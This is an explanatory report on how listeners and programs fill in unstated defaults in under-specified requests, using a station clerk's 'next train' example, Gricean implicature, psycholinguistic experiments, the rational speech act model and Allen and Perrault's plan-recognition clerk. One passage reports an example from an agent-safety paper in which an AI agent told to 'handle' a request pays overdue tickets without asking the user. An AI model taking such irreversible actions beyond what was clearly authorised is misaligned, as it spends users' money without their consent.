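# Default assumptions in reading a user's request: why a system takes "the train" to mean the next one

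## What a request leaves unsaid, and the three ways to respond

A default assumption is a value or reading that a listener adopts when the speaker hasn't specified one, and gives up when there is evidence against it. People rely on such assumptions whenever they ask for something, because spelling out everything they wanted would take too long. Whoever answers has to fill in the rest. So does a computer program that takes requests in ordinary language, whether it only looks up a timetable or also buys the ticket.

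A traveller walks up to a station's information desk at 14:05 and asks, "When does the train to Montreal leave?" A slow train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 19:40, an express leaves at 14:30 and arrives at 18:50, and another train leaves at 17:00. The clerk answers "ten past two". Strictly speaking, the question has no answer, because more than one train goes to Montreal, but hardly any clerk would say so.

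It makes sense to assume she means the next train because she is standing in the station, and people who ask about a departure there usually want to be on it. Trains that have already gone are no use to her, and of the rest, the earliest is the one she could miss by waiting. If she hears about the 14:10 but wanted the 17:00, she still has time to ask again. If she wanted the 14:10, an answer about the 17:00 will probably make her miss it.

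By then the clerk has assumed that she is travelling today, from this station, to the Montreal in Quebec. Interpreting "next" requires several more default assumptions.

| What "next" could mean | Answer at 14:05 |
|---|---|
| Next to depart | 14:10 |
| Next that she can catch on foot | 14:10 if she can reach the platform in five minutes, otherwise 14:30 |
| Next with a free seat | 14:10, 14:30 or 17:00, depending on bookings |
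| First to arrive | 14:30 |

On a quiet day, the 14:10 slow train leaves first, from the nearest platform, and is half empty. The clerk names it as "the next train" without noticing that he chose between departure time, walking time and seats, because the same train is best on all three. The express leaves twenty minutes later but reaches Montreal fifty minutes sooner, so a traveller who cares about arrival time would mean the express, even when nothing is wrong.

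### Under-specified, vague and ambiguous

An *under-specified request* is one whose words and context together leave more than one course of action open. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses the same criterion for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It counts a query as underspecified when the query and the available context are not enough to determine the intended sequence of actions, and notes that the same query may be well specified in another context. The traveller's question, for example, would be complete at a rural station with one Montreal train a day.

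A detail missing from a request matters when filling it in differently would change what the helper should do. The traveller has not said which carriage she would like, but the clerk can ignore this because it makes no difference to his answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says he is going to visit one of them. He has not said which sister, but that matters only to someone who needs to know where he is going.

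Vagueness is another matter. A vague word has borderline cases: some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If the traveller had asked for an early train, the clerk might wonder whether 11:00 counts, and she might not know either. Ambiguity, in the strict sense, belongs to words or sentences with more than one meaning, such as "bat", which names both an animal and a piece of sporting equipment. Nothing in the Montreal question has two meanings of that kind. The clerk understands every word and still has three trains to choose from. (Usage varies, and some linguists say "vagueness" where this report says "under-specification".)

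The same encyclopedia entry gives an example in which the default depends on the setting. Someone orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked or raw. A restaurant customer who is served raw steak will be annoyed and protest that this was not what he meant, but raw is the right way to fill the same order at a butcher's counter.

An *exception* is a fact that cancels a default in a particular case. If the traveller has a reservation for the 17:00, the clerk should drop the 14:10, but he can still use the default for the next person in the queue. An exception doesn't always provide a replacement. If the traveller has a bicycle and the slow train, the 14:10, doesn't carry bicycles, the clerk can rule it out but still has two other trains to consider.

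When the clerk goes from "she asked about the train" to "she means the 14:10", he makes a *defeasible inference*, one that is reasonable given what he knows but that he may withdraw if he learns more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes people who reason this way as drawing conclusions tentatively and reserving the right to retract them. In ordinary mathematical logic, as *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* explains, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added, so logicians had to devise separate formal rules for defaults.

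### Frequency, and "she would have said so"

One justification for the clerk's guess is that most people who ask this question at this desk mean the next train, so a clerk who always answers with the next train will usually be right. He needs no theory of conversation for this, only experience of the desk. But that experience may not apply elsewhere. At a suburban travel agency, where customers plan holidays, most people who use the same words may mean a train next month, and a clerk who moved there would have to learn a new default.

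The other justification comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treated talk as a cooperative effort in which each party expects the other to contribute whatever the shared purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped its more specific maxims into four categories: quantity, quality, relation and manner. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, but no more. Grice compared this to mending a car, where a helper who is asked for four screws should hand over four, rather than two or six.

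Grice wrote as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, though he admitted that his scheme needed widening to cover attempts to influence what other people do. A request is such an attempt, but his general pattern of reasoning still fits it fairly well. The traveller said "the train" and added no restriction. The clerk has no reason to doubt that she wants a useful answer. If she were going on Sunday, she would know that he needed to be told, so she would have said so. She can also see that he will reason this way, and she has done nothing to stop him. He may therefore take her to mean the next train.

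Grice called something a speaker conveys this way a conversational implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradicting herself, as in "When does the train to Montreal leave? I'm going on Sunday." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice had in mind cases where the parties talk in order to reach a shared goal and know that they share it. So the reasoning doesn't apply to an inspector who asks about the Montreal train to test whether the clerk knows his timetable.

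The clerk's reply has implicatures too. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implies that the garage is open, or at least may be, since the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. Similarly, by answering "ten past two", the clerk implies that the traveller can still catch the 14:10. If the platform is a ten-minute walk away, the clerk has misled her even though the departure time is correct.

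Frequency and Grice's reasoning usually lead to the same default, so they are easy to confuse. The computer scientist John McCarthy distinguishes them in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), using the example of a customer who hires someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly. If the builder puts a top on and the customer complains that the cage was for a penguin, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned it. McCarthy argues that this convention of assuming a bird can fly unless told otherwise does not depend on most birds being able to fly. If most of the birds that people ordered cages for were flightless, most customers would have to mention the exception, but people who followed the convention would still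 understand each other.

A convention determines who had the duty to speak up, but how often the guess is right depends on how often people mean the next train. A station could adopt the rule that "the train" means the next departure even if most of its customers wanted some other train. The rule would be tiresome, but it would work if customers knew it, which is a lot to assume. A guess based on what most travellers want can be right even for a traveller who has never heard of the rule, provided she wants what most of the others want.

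Researchers disagree about whether listeners draw these inferences by default. Bart Geurts thinks they do not. In *Quantity Implicatures*, he argues that the listener should ask whether the speaker might believe the stronger thing she did not say, and should conclude only as much as the answer supports. On this view, the clerk has no standing rule about what silence means and has to consider what this traveller is likely to have in mind. This matters to anyone building a system, because a judgement about one person's beliefs can't be stored in a table the way a rule can.

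### What the traveller could not have said

The argument that she would have said so depends on a condition that people noticed long before Grice. Geurts quotes John Stuart Mill's remark from 1865 that if I tell you I saw some of your children today, you may infer that I did not see them all, because I would probably have said so if I had. But Mill adds that you can presume this only if I must have known whether the children I saw were all of them.

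*Explaining quantity implicatures* argues that if a speaker says John has two children, the maxim of quantity shows at most that she does not know of any more. To conclude that she knows there are no more, the listener must also assume that she is an expert on the matter.

A traveller who asks when the train leaves does not know the timetable well. If she has never heard of the express, the clerk cannot infer from her silence about it that she does not want it. Grice gives a similar example, in which a man who is asked where a friend lives replies "Somewhere in the South of France". He says less than the questioner needs because he could not say more without going beyond his evidence. The traveller likewise says "the train" because, as far as she knows, there is only one.

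The traveller's silence supports only some of the clerk's defaults. She knows what day she is travelling, so her silence about the day is good evidence that she means today. She does not know about the express or the bookings, so her silence about them is not evidence of what she wants. Some facts fall in between. She may know that she has a bad knee but not that the platform lies across a footbridge, and so not realise that her knee is relevant.

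What most travellers want can justify some of these defaults, but only if we judge that by which train they choose after hearing about both. If most would then take the express, a clerk who says "ten past two" answers the literal question but doesn't help most people get what they want. The number of passengers who board the 14:10 after he has sent them there doesn't show which train they would have chosen if they had known about both.

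### Answering silently, naming the assumption, or asking

Faced with an under-specified request, a helper who intends to help can do one of three things.

One response is to act on a *silent default*, an assumption the user isn't told about. Answering "Ten past two" when a traveller asks about "the train" silently assumes she means the next one. No response is better when the assumption is right, because this one takes no extra time and asks nothing more of her, but she alone bears the consequences if it is wrong.

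The clerk can make a *stated assumption*, which means acting on the default and naming it so that the traveller can correct it. Sometimes one word is enough, as in "The *next* one leaves at ten past two." If she is going on Sunday, she will now object. But this alerts her only to the assumption he names, and "next" doesn't tell her which train arrives first. For that, he would need to say something like "The slow train goes at ten past two, but the express at half past gets in first." This makes the answer longer and takes more of her attention. He also can't do it for every assumption, because reciting that he was assuming today, this station and the Montreal in Quebec would make it hard for her to notice the one she might want to change.

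Or he can ask a *clarifying question* before he answers, such as whether she wants the first train to leave or the first to arrive. She would also learn from the question that there is an express. But asking takes a turn of conversation, and only five minutes are left before the 14:10. There is no use asking her something she cannot answer, such as whether she minds platform 9. Whether a question is worth the delay depends on how likely his guess is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

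People do not often ask for clarification. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building game in which one player sees the target structure and gives instructions, and the other places the blocks. They counted 3.1% of utterances as clarification questions and found only one near an ambiguous "this" or "that". The builders mostly acted on the reading they presumed and repaired the result afterwards. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", went ahead and then had to make extensive revisions that a question might have prevented. Builders also had a habit of doing the work and then asking "like that?", which serves much the same purpose as stating an assumption, except that the finished blocks show what was assumed. Repair was easier in this game, though, because blocks are easy to move and the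 instructor could see each one being placed.

A traveller will notice some of a clerk's wrong defaults at once, but not others. If she is going on Sunday and the clerk says "ten past two, platform 4, you'd better run", she corrects him and loses only a few seconds. But if she would have preferred the express and he directs her to the slow train, she reaches Montreal at 19:40 without ever learning that she could have been there at 18:50. She has no complaint to make, so the clerk hears of no problem and grows a little more confident in his default.

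Mistakes of this kind can have larger stakes when a program acts for the user. She and her colleagues point out that an agent's tool calls may transfer money, send emails or modify files without the user immediately realising it. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets, although the user might have preferred to reject the request or just hear about it. They think the agent should have shown the user what was pending and asked what to do. If it had paid and then told the user, the user would at least have known, but the money would already have been spent.

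The express is the harder case because the traveller had never heard of it. She could not have asked for it, so the clerk was wrong to infer anything from her not mentioning it, and she will not notice his mistake.

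## How people fill in what they are not told

The clerk and the traveller are invented, but psychologists have asked equally under-specified questions of real people going about their day. One of these, "Do you have the time, please?", leaves open how exact the answer should be. Someone whose watch shows 3:08 can say "3:08" or "ten past three".

### Telling a stranger the time

In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) had experimenters ask people in public places in France for the time and note each answer without looking at anyone's watch. The researchers then counted how many answers were multiples of five minutes. Because a fifth of all times are multiples of five anyway, they estimated the percentage of people who rounded by subtracting 20 from the percentage of such answers and dividing by 0.8. If 60% of the answers were multiples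 of five, for example, an estimated half of the people were rounding.

People might round simply to save themselves trouble, since it takes some care to read 3:08 off a dial with a mark every five minutes. On a digital watch, though, the exact time is the easy answer and rounding takes extra work. Outside a science university in Paris, 97% of the students with analogue watches rounded, but so did 57% of those with digital ones. The researchers think the digital group did the extra work for the asker's sake. A round number is easier to take in, and it serves most purposes just as well because appointments and television programmes usually start on the hour or half hour. (They name train timetables as the one regular exception.)

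Habit could also explain this result. People who are used to hearing times in fives may say them that way without considering the asker. But habit alone can't explain the second experiment, in a shopping centre in Lille, where everyone questioned had an analogue watch. Of the people who were simply asked the time, 94% rounded their answer, compared with 49% of those who were asked by an experimenter holding a watch that he or she said was going wrong.

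In the third experiment, in the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, the experimenters asked for the time and added that they had an appointment at, say, half past two. 97% of people rounded the time when the appointment was more than a quarter of an hour away, compared with 75% when it was closer. Nobody had told them that a minute or two might matter, but some seem to have worked it out from the appointment and the time on their own watches.

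Rounding the time seems to be a default, with exceptions when the person asking has a broken watch or an approaching appointment. But about half of people still gave a rounded time to a man who was trying to set his watch, though they had a reason to be exact. Van der Henst and colleagues attribute this to laziness, respondents' doubts about their own watches, or both.

### Asking a shop when it closes

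For *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark had a friendly-sounding woman telephone 950 merchants in California, ask each of them a single question and write down the reply. Some of her questions, taken literally, covered less than she probably wanted to know.

A merchant can fully answer "Do you close before seven tonight?" with "yes" or "no", but only 13% of the 30 merchants who were asked answered with only that word. Another 57% said yes or no and then gave the closing time, and 27% gave only the time. The merchants who gave the time assumed that someone who asks about seven o'clock probably wants to know when the shop closes.

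The caller's apparent purpose affected the answers. She asked 100 liquor merchants whether a fifth of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than $5. She first told half of them that she wanted to buy some bourbon and the other half that she had $5 to spend. About two-thirds of each group told her the price. But only half of the merchants told she wanted bourbon said "yes" or "no", compared with 67% of those told she had $5. A caller with exactly $5 needed an answer to the literal question. The difference wasn't large and only just reached statistical significance.

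The credit-card experiment comes closest to the reasoning that "she would have said so". A caller phoned 200 restaurants and asked each restaurant one of four questions. At the time, diners in Palo Alto used five kinds of credit card. The table covers the restaurants that could truthfully have answered yes.

| "Do you accept ..." | Restaurateurs who said which cards they took |
|---|---|
| "Master Charge cards?" | 6% |
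| "American Express cards?" | 0% |
| "credit cards?" | 54% |
| "any kinds of credit cards?" | 89% |

Clark explains the pattern by saying that the restaurateur can guess which cards the caller has from what she could have said but didn't. If she had only a Master Charge card, she would ask about Master Charge, and "yes" would be enough. If she had all five cards, she would just say "credit cards", since any would do. Asking about "any kinds of credit cards" suggests that she has several but not all, so she needs the list.

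The restaurateurs also thought about what their own answers would imply. When the caller asked about credit cards in general, everyone who took only one kind named it, but only 60% of those who took all five said so. A bare "yes" would have misled her only in the first case. Of the 16 who took no cards, 38% volunteered that she could pay by personal cheque. One man told her they accepted credit cards but were closed that night.

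A station clerk who answered the same way would mention the express. The restaurateur who offers to take a cheque only needs to know why people ask about credit cards, and doesn't have to infer anything from the caller's silence about cheques.

Clark couldn't see what the merchants were thinking, but he suspected that many weren't sure what the caller meant. A merchant who says "Yes, we take Visa and Master Charge" answers her question whether or not she wanted the list. This is often the easiest way to deal with an under-specified question, because it takes only a few extra words. It doesn't work for someone who has to act on a request, since a clerk can name two trains but shouldn't sell the traveller a ticket for each.

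### Automatic defaults or reasoning in context

These experiments recorded people's answers but not how they arrived at them. People might apply a general rule and drop it when something conflicts with it, or they might work out each case from the situation. Linguists and psychologists have debated this mostly using the inference from "some" to "not all", as in Mill's remark about the children. They call it a scalar inference, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger.

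The linguist Stephen Levinson thinks that hearers draw such inferences by default. *Some utterances are underinformative*, an experimental paper discussed below, quotes his rule of thumb as "What isn't said isn't (the case)." On this view, if Jane tells Henry that some of the guests have arrived, he immediately concludes that not all of them have, without considering why she is telling him. He drops that conclusion only if the context rules it out. Levinson's reason is that people think faster than they speak, so they save time if the hearer fills in the standard parts of the message.

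Relevance theorists such as Dan Sperber, Deirdre Wilson and Robyn Carston disagree. They think a hearer stops at the first interpretation that tells him enough to be worth the effort. In *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, Noveck and Sperber (2007) imagine that Henry has promised to fetch the dessert as soon as guests start to arrive. He is in the garage when Jane shouts that some of them are here. He should go now, and he has no reason to wonder whether everyone has come. Suppose instead that he is in the kitchen and must put the fish in the oven once everybody has arrived. If he has been wondering whether everyone is here, he will conclude from the same words that some guests are still missing.

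Noveck and Sperber also doubt that the default would save time. Suppose the context shows the default inference to be wrong a third of the time. A hearer who relies on the default draws the inference every time and then has to undo a third of those inferences. A hearer who considers the context first may need more effort for each inference, but draws it only two-thirds of the time. Which approach is more efficient depends on how often the default fails, and Noveck and Sperber say they have no statistics on that.

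The two accounts lead to different predictions about timing. If people automatically take "some" to mean "some but not all", they should need extra time to reach the plain meaning, "some and possibly all". If they add "not all" only when they have a reason to, they should reach the plain meaning faster. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested this by asking people to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true if "some" allows "all" and false if it means "some but not all".

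Bott and Noveck ran four experiments. In the first, they told people which meaning of "some" to use, and people were slower and less accurate with "some but not all". That meaning required the answer "false", which may take longer to give, so in the second experiment both meanings led to the same response. The result held. In the third, people chose their own reading, and those who read "some" as "some but not all" took longest. In the fourth, they varied how long people had to respond, and people chose that reading more often when they had more time.

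Huang and Snedeker (2009) found that people were slow to take "some" to mean "not all". They tracked listeners' eyes during instructions such as "Point to the girl that has some of the socks", so no one had to judge a strange sentence. One girl in the display had two of four socks, and another had all three soccer balls. "Socks" and "soccer" begin with the same sound, so for a moment listeners could use only "some" to work out which girl was meant. If they had taken it to mean "not all" at once, they should have settled on the girl with the socks straight away, but they were substantially delayed.

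Noveck and Sperber add evidence from children. In one of Noveck's studies, about 87% of children aged eight and ten accepted statements such as "Some giraffes have long necks", against 41% of adults, who tended to object that all giraffes do. In work by Papafragou and Musolino, five-year-olds drew the inference from "some" to "not all" more often after some training and when the story made "all" matter, for instance when Mickey Mouse had boasted that he was good at getting hoops round a pole. This suggests that context helps. But children also have to learn habits, so adults may draw the inference more often without reasoning it out each time.

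Other researchers have challenged the timing results. Grodner, Klein and colleagues (2010), in *"Some", And Possibly All, Scalar Inferences Are Not Delayed*, concluded that listeners can immediately take "some" to mean "some but not all". Huang and Snedeker (2018), in *Some inferences still take time*, defended the view that this inference is delayed, taking into account how the speaker says the sentence and how predictable it is.

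It also isn't clear what the slow responses measure. Most researchers attribute them to the work of drawing the inference. Ronderos and Noveck (2023), in *Slowdowns in scalar implicature processing*, investigated whether part of the delay comes from adjusting to what the speaker is trying to convey. This seems a reasonable worry, since hardly anyone would say "Some elephants are mammals" in conversation, and a reader may well pause to wonder what the point is.

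Levinson's supporters can also object that the experiments tested a theory he never quite stated. Bott and Noveck acknowledge that he made no explicit predictions about processing times, and they use a separate name for the model they derived from his work. Hearers might have a default that takes a moment to apply, which would contradict the claim that the default is instant and automatic, but not the claim that it exists.

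On balance, the evidence counts against a rule that people apply automatically to the word "some" in every situation. It is less certain how far this finding extends to "the train", because nobody timed station clerks. A clerk who has heard the same question thousands of times may have a ready answer even if people have no general habit of interpreting what is left unsaid in a fixed way. Rounding the time seems to be a practised habit of this kind, which people adjust, though not always, when they notice a reason to.

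### "She would have said so" as arithmetic

Clark's restaurateurs compared what the caller said with what she could have said. The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, makes the same comparison with probabilities. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what the words mean and how common each intention is, and calculates which words a speaker would choose when talking to him. A real listener can then infer from the words he hears what such a speaker probably meant.

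Suppose that 70% of the travellers who come to the desk want the next train and 30% want a later one. A traveller can say "the train", which fits both. She can also be explicit and say "the next train" or "the later train", which removes all doubt but takes a little more effort. To allow for the effort, we multiply the score of any explicit wording by 0.5. (All of these numbers are made up.)

If the literal listener hears "the train", he still thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she wants the next train and a 0.3 chance that she wants a later one. If he hears an explicit phrase, he is certain which one she wants.

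The speaker scores each wording by how likely it is to get her meaning across to him, multiplied by the cost factor. If she wants the next train, "the train" scores 0.7 and "the next train" scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The model has a setting called rationality, which controls how strongly she prefers the better wording. At rationality 1, she chooses in proportion to the scores:

- If she wants the next train, she says "the train" with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583.
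- If she wants a later train, "the train" scores only 0.3, so she says it with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375.

Out of 100 travellers, about 41 (70 × 0.583) want the next train and say "the train", while about 11 (30 × 0.375) want a later one and use the same words. So when the clerk hears "the train", the probability that the traveller wants the next one rises from 70% to 41 in 52, or about 78%.

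At rationality 4, the speaker raises each score to the fourth power before she compares them, so small advantages become large ones:

- If she wants the next train, the scores are 0.7⁴ = 0.2401 and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and she says "the train" with probability 0.2401 / 0.3026 = 0.793.
- If she wants a later train, the scores are 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 and 0.0625, and she says "the train" with probability 0.0081 / 0.0706 = 0.115.

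The clerk multiplies by the prior probabilities as before. He gets 0.7 × 0.793 = 0.555 for the next train and 0.3 × 0.115 = 0.034 for a later one. The probability that she wants the next train is 0.555 / (0.555 + 0.034), or about 94%.

The clerk's extra confidence comes from knowing that travellers who want a later train tend to say so. They know he leans towards the next one, so he would probably misunderstand them if they said only "the train". In this example, the lack of detail can only strengthen a default that the clerk already has. If his prior were 50%, both kinds of traveller would be equally likely to say "the train", and he would still be at 50% after hearing it, at any level of rationality.

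The clerk should also be less sure of the default when being explicit takes more effort. If the cost factor were 0.1 instead of 0.5, many travellers who wanted a later train would just say "the train". At rationality 1, the clerk should then be only about 73% sure that "the train" means the next one. Someone who is in a hurry or typing on a phone may leave out details that she would have mentioned to a patient clerk.

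The clerk can be overconfident if he assumes that travellers choose their words more carefully than they do. If he thinks their rationality is 4 when it is really 1, he will be 94% sure but right only 78% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the traveller knows what else she could have said. If she thinks there is only one train to Montreal, she will say "the train" whichever one would suit her best. The probability that she says it is then 1 in both cases, so the clerk's estimate stays at its initial 70%.

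The model doesn't settle whether defaults are automatic. A clerk could reason roughly this way with every traveller, or he could have learned long ago that "the train" nearly always means the next one.

### What people bother to ask about

The builders in the block-building dialogues that Madge and colleagues studied almost never asked about ambiguous wording, even though a clarifying question seems the obvious remedy when the probabilities are close. To find out whether language models would do the same, the researchers gave several models the conversation up to a certain point and had them reply in the builder's place.

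The clearest comparison involved phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the game. One player asked for a tower "on top of the red end" when the red blocks had two ends. There were 16 spatial ambiguities like this, and the human builders asked about none of them at the time. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, asked five relevant questions, including which end was the red end. The older Llama 2 13B asked none with the ordinary instructions, but asked one or three when prompted to reason step by step.

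People did ask about other things. When a player told the builder to add two blocks without mentioning a colour, the builder asked, "what color blocks?" Others asked which way a row should run, or whether they were about to repeat a pattern on the other side. The models asked some of these questions too, but overall they asked about ambiguous wording more often than people did, and about gaps in the task less often.

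Clark's merchants also show that people are willing to check when they can see that the answer depends on it. When the caller asked about closing time, 14% of the liquor merchants interrupted to check something or repeated part of the question to themselves. When she asked about the price of whiskey, around 60% did. They had to be sure that she was asking for the price and not just whether they had any, and that she meant a fifth of Jim Beam and not a quart of something else.

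Much of the ambiguous wording in the building game made no difference to what the builder should do. If the player with the plan says "that's great", the builder doesn't need to know whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. A program might detect this ambiguity where the builder missed or ignored it, but asking about it would waste the player's time. So a model that asks more questions than people do isn't necessarily better at the job.

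The builders aren't an ideal standard either. One of them guessed wrong about what "the previous one" meant and had to redo the work. A model given the same instruction asked which blocks the player had in mind, which might well have saved some trouble. Madge and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' questions would have led to better structures or faster building, so we can't tell how many were worth asking.

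The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the people. The prompt required the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, so they were likely to ask more often than a builder who just wanted to get on with the game. In addition, one person judged which questions were relevant.

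## The station clerk: inferring a traveller's plan

In the late 1970s, while finishing a doctorate at the University of Toronto, James Allen wrote a program that played the clerk at a railway station's information booth. He developed the theory behind it with Raymond Perrault, also at Toronto, and Philip Cohen. Like the merchants Clark telephoned, the program had to work out why someone was asking a question.

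The method is called *plan recognition*, working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they say or do. A passenger's question is one step in a plan, such as catching a train. If the clerk can reconstruct the plan, he can see which parts of it she can't manage without his help. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) gives an example much like Grice's garage. Someone asks where the nearest service station is and is told, "It's closed." The reply makes sense only if the person answering has realised that the asker wants to use the service station.

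### From a question back to a goal

Allen's program describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. To pass you the salt, I must have it, and afterwards you have it. It describes speech the same way. To tell a passenger when a train leaves, the clerk must know the time and want to tell her, and afterwards she knows it too.

A passenger can plan by working backwards from her goal. She wants to be on the train, so she has to be at the right gate at the right time, so she needs to know the gate and the time. She thinks the clerk knows them, so she asks him. The clerk hears only her question and has to reason in the other direction. Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, give him rules for this, including the following:

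| Rule | If the clerk believes she wants ... | he may guess that she wants ... |
|---|---|---|
| Action-effect | an action to happen | its effects |
| Precondition-action | a precondition of some action to hold | that action to happen |
| Body-action | a step of a larger action to happen | the larger action |
| Know-positive | to know whether something is true | it to be true |
| Know-negative | to know whether something is true | it to be false |

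These are defeasible inferences, and the last two contradict each other. Someone who asks whether the buffet is open probably hopes that it is, while someone who asks whether the train is cancelled probably hopes that it isn't. (Perrault later turned to default logic, a formal system for rules that hold unless something contradicts them.)

Rules this loose could lead the clerk to infer almost any plan, so he also starts with a short list of goals that passengers usually have. The 1978 paper lists two: to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. The program builds partial plans forward from the passenger's words and backward from these goals, then tries to connect them.

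The system rates partial plans as it builds them and works on the most promising one first. It lowers a plan's rating if the passenger wouldn't be able to carry out one of the remaining actions, or if an action would bring about something that is already true or that she doesn't want. When it could draw several incompatible conclusions from the same point, it divides that point's rating among them.

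### "The 3:15 train to Windsor?"

Perrault and colleagues describe what happens when a passenger says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The program treats the words as a request about a train to Windsor, with 3:15 as either the departure or the arrival time. It does this without first turning them into a full sentence.

The booth is in Toronto, so anyone meeting a train there is meeting one bound for Toronto. This train is going to Windsor, so the passenger must want to board it. The clerk then looks for *obstacles*, the parts of her plan she can't easily achieve without help. She mentioned the time, so she already knows it. She probably doesn't know where the train leaves from, so he says "Gate 8".

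The passenger never mentioned a gate. To see that she needs to know which one to use, the clerk has to represent her as knowing that the train has a gate but not which gate it is. To plan to ask her a question, he also has to be able to believe that she knows something he doesn't.

Obstacles also explain why a clerk gives the gate to someone who asked only for the time. In another of the paper's examples, a passenger asks "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" and the clerk answers "At 6:15 at Gate 7". She will need both to board. The paper also gives an alternative answer, "There won't be one until tomorrow." Strictly speaking, tomorrow's first train is the next train, and the clerk could give only its departure time. But a passenger who heard only "6:15" might wait at the station all evening. The clerk mentions tomorrow in case she hoped to leave today.

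The papers are less clear about when the clerk should stop. In a third example, a passenger asks "When is the Windsor train?" and is eventually told "3:15" but not the gate. She seems to have the same plan as the passenger bound for Montreal and the same need to know the gate. Perhaps she can read it off a board, or perhaps the example was about something else, but the method as described doesn't explain the difference.

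The third example is mainly about what to do when two plans fit. "The Windsor train" could be going to Windsor or coming from it, so the clerk can't tell whether the passenger wants to board it or meet it. He makes finding out a goal of his own, so he asks, "The train to Windsor?" He is asking about one of the two readings, so she only has to confirm it. She says yes, and he tells her the time.

### Where the particular train comes from

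The clerk's question settles which way the train is going. It doesn't settle which train to Windsor she means, if there are several.

| What the passenger says | What singles out the train |
|---|---|
| "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" | She gives the time and the destination |
| "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" | She says "next" |
| "When is the Windsor train?" | Nothing, once the direction is clear |

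None of the papers by Perrault, Allen and Cohen discussed here contains a rule that an unspecified train is the next to depart. In the first two examples, the clerk doesn't need one, because the passenger has already identified the train. The third is written as if there were only one train to Windsor. That train leaves at 3:15 in every example that gives its time.

The definitions in Perrault and Allen's paper show where such a rule would have to go. To tell someone a train's departure time, the clerk must know what it is. They define this as meaning that exactly one thing fits the description "the departure time of that train", and that the clerk believes of that thing that it is the only one that fits. Their example is a train called TRAIN1. Once the program has TRAIN1, the definition works well, because one train has one departure time.

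But the traveller asks about "the train to Montreal", not "TRAIN1", and there are three trains to Montreal. No single time fits "the departure time of the train to Montreal", so by the strict definition the clerk doesn't know it, even with the timetable in front of him. Something has to replace her phrase with one particular train before he can use the rules for telling her things. If the timetable has only one train to each city, looking up the destination will identify the train, and nobody will notice that this involved a choice.

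Suppose we put all three trains into the plan recogniser instead. Boarding any of them would be a sensible plan, so each plan would get a third of the rating, and the clerk would have to ask which train she meant. The heuristics could rule out a train that she couldn't reach in time to board. But if she could catch both the 14:10 and the 17:00, they could not choose the 14:10, because they don't take into account which train people usually mean.

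A programmer could easily add the rule "choose the earliest train the traveller can still catch", but this default would still have to be justified by frequency or by Grice's reasoning. Plan recognition explains why she wants a train and what she needs to know to board it, but it doesn't justify the default.

Perrault and colleagues point out that "John wants to take a train" can mean either that he wants to take a specific train or that any train will do. If any train will do, the clerk can choose one for the traveller, but if she has a specific train in mind, the clerk needs to find out which.

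### "Do you know when the train leaves?"

Passengers often don't ask for what they want directly. A person who asks "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" has, taken literally, asked about the clerk's knowledge. Allen and Perrault (1979), in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, show how the clerk can get from this to "Yes, at 3:15":

1. She wants to know whether he knows the departure time.
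2. So she may want him to know it, by the know-positive rule.
3. He can't tell her the time unless he knows it, so she may want him to tell her.
4. If he tells her, she will know the time, so that may be what she wants.

The clerk says "yes" to address the first step and "at 3:15" to address the last. Many of Clark's merchants did much the same when they said yes and then gave the price.

The passenger may have expected only a yes or no, in which case the clerk added the time to be helpful. Or she may have been asking for the time indirectly and meant him to work that out. If he can't tell her the time, he can just answer the literal question in the first case, but in the second he should explain why he can't tell her. Sometimes the literal reading is right, for example when a parent leaving a child at the station asks "Do you know when the train leaves?" to check that the child remembers.

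The clerk and the traveller both know that he can reason this way, and he uses this to decide whether she meant him to draw the inference, an approach close to Grice's. Perrault and Allen therefore have the clerk assume, where possible, that she intended him to reach his conclusion. But if several conflicting conclusions are equally available, she could not have counted on him to choose the right one, so he should fall back on what he can infer without that assumption. For the same reason, a clerk should be cautious about "the train" when three trains fit equally well.

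The clerk is also more likely to look past the literal question when its answer is already obvious. If we both know that you have the salt, the answer to "Do you have the salt?" would tell me nothing new, so you should look for a further purpose in my question. You can infer from the precondition-action rule that I want you to pass the salt, since you need to have it to do so.

Expectations can also lead a listener to take "Can you ...?" as a literal question rather than the usual request. Perrault and Allen imagine someone who tells a room of job applicants that he wants to know how many of them can write a program to sort and merge data. If he then asks each of them "Can you write a sort/merge?", nobody should start writing one, because his first remark showed that he wants to know whether they can.

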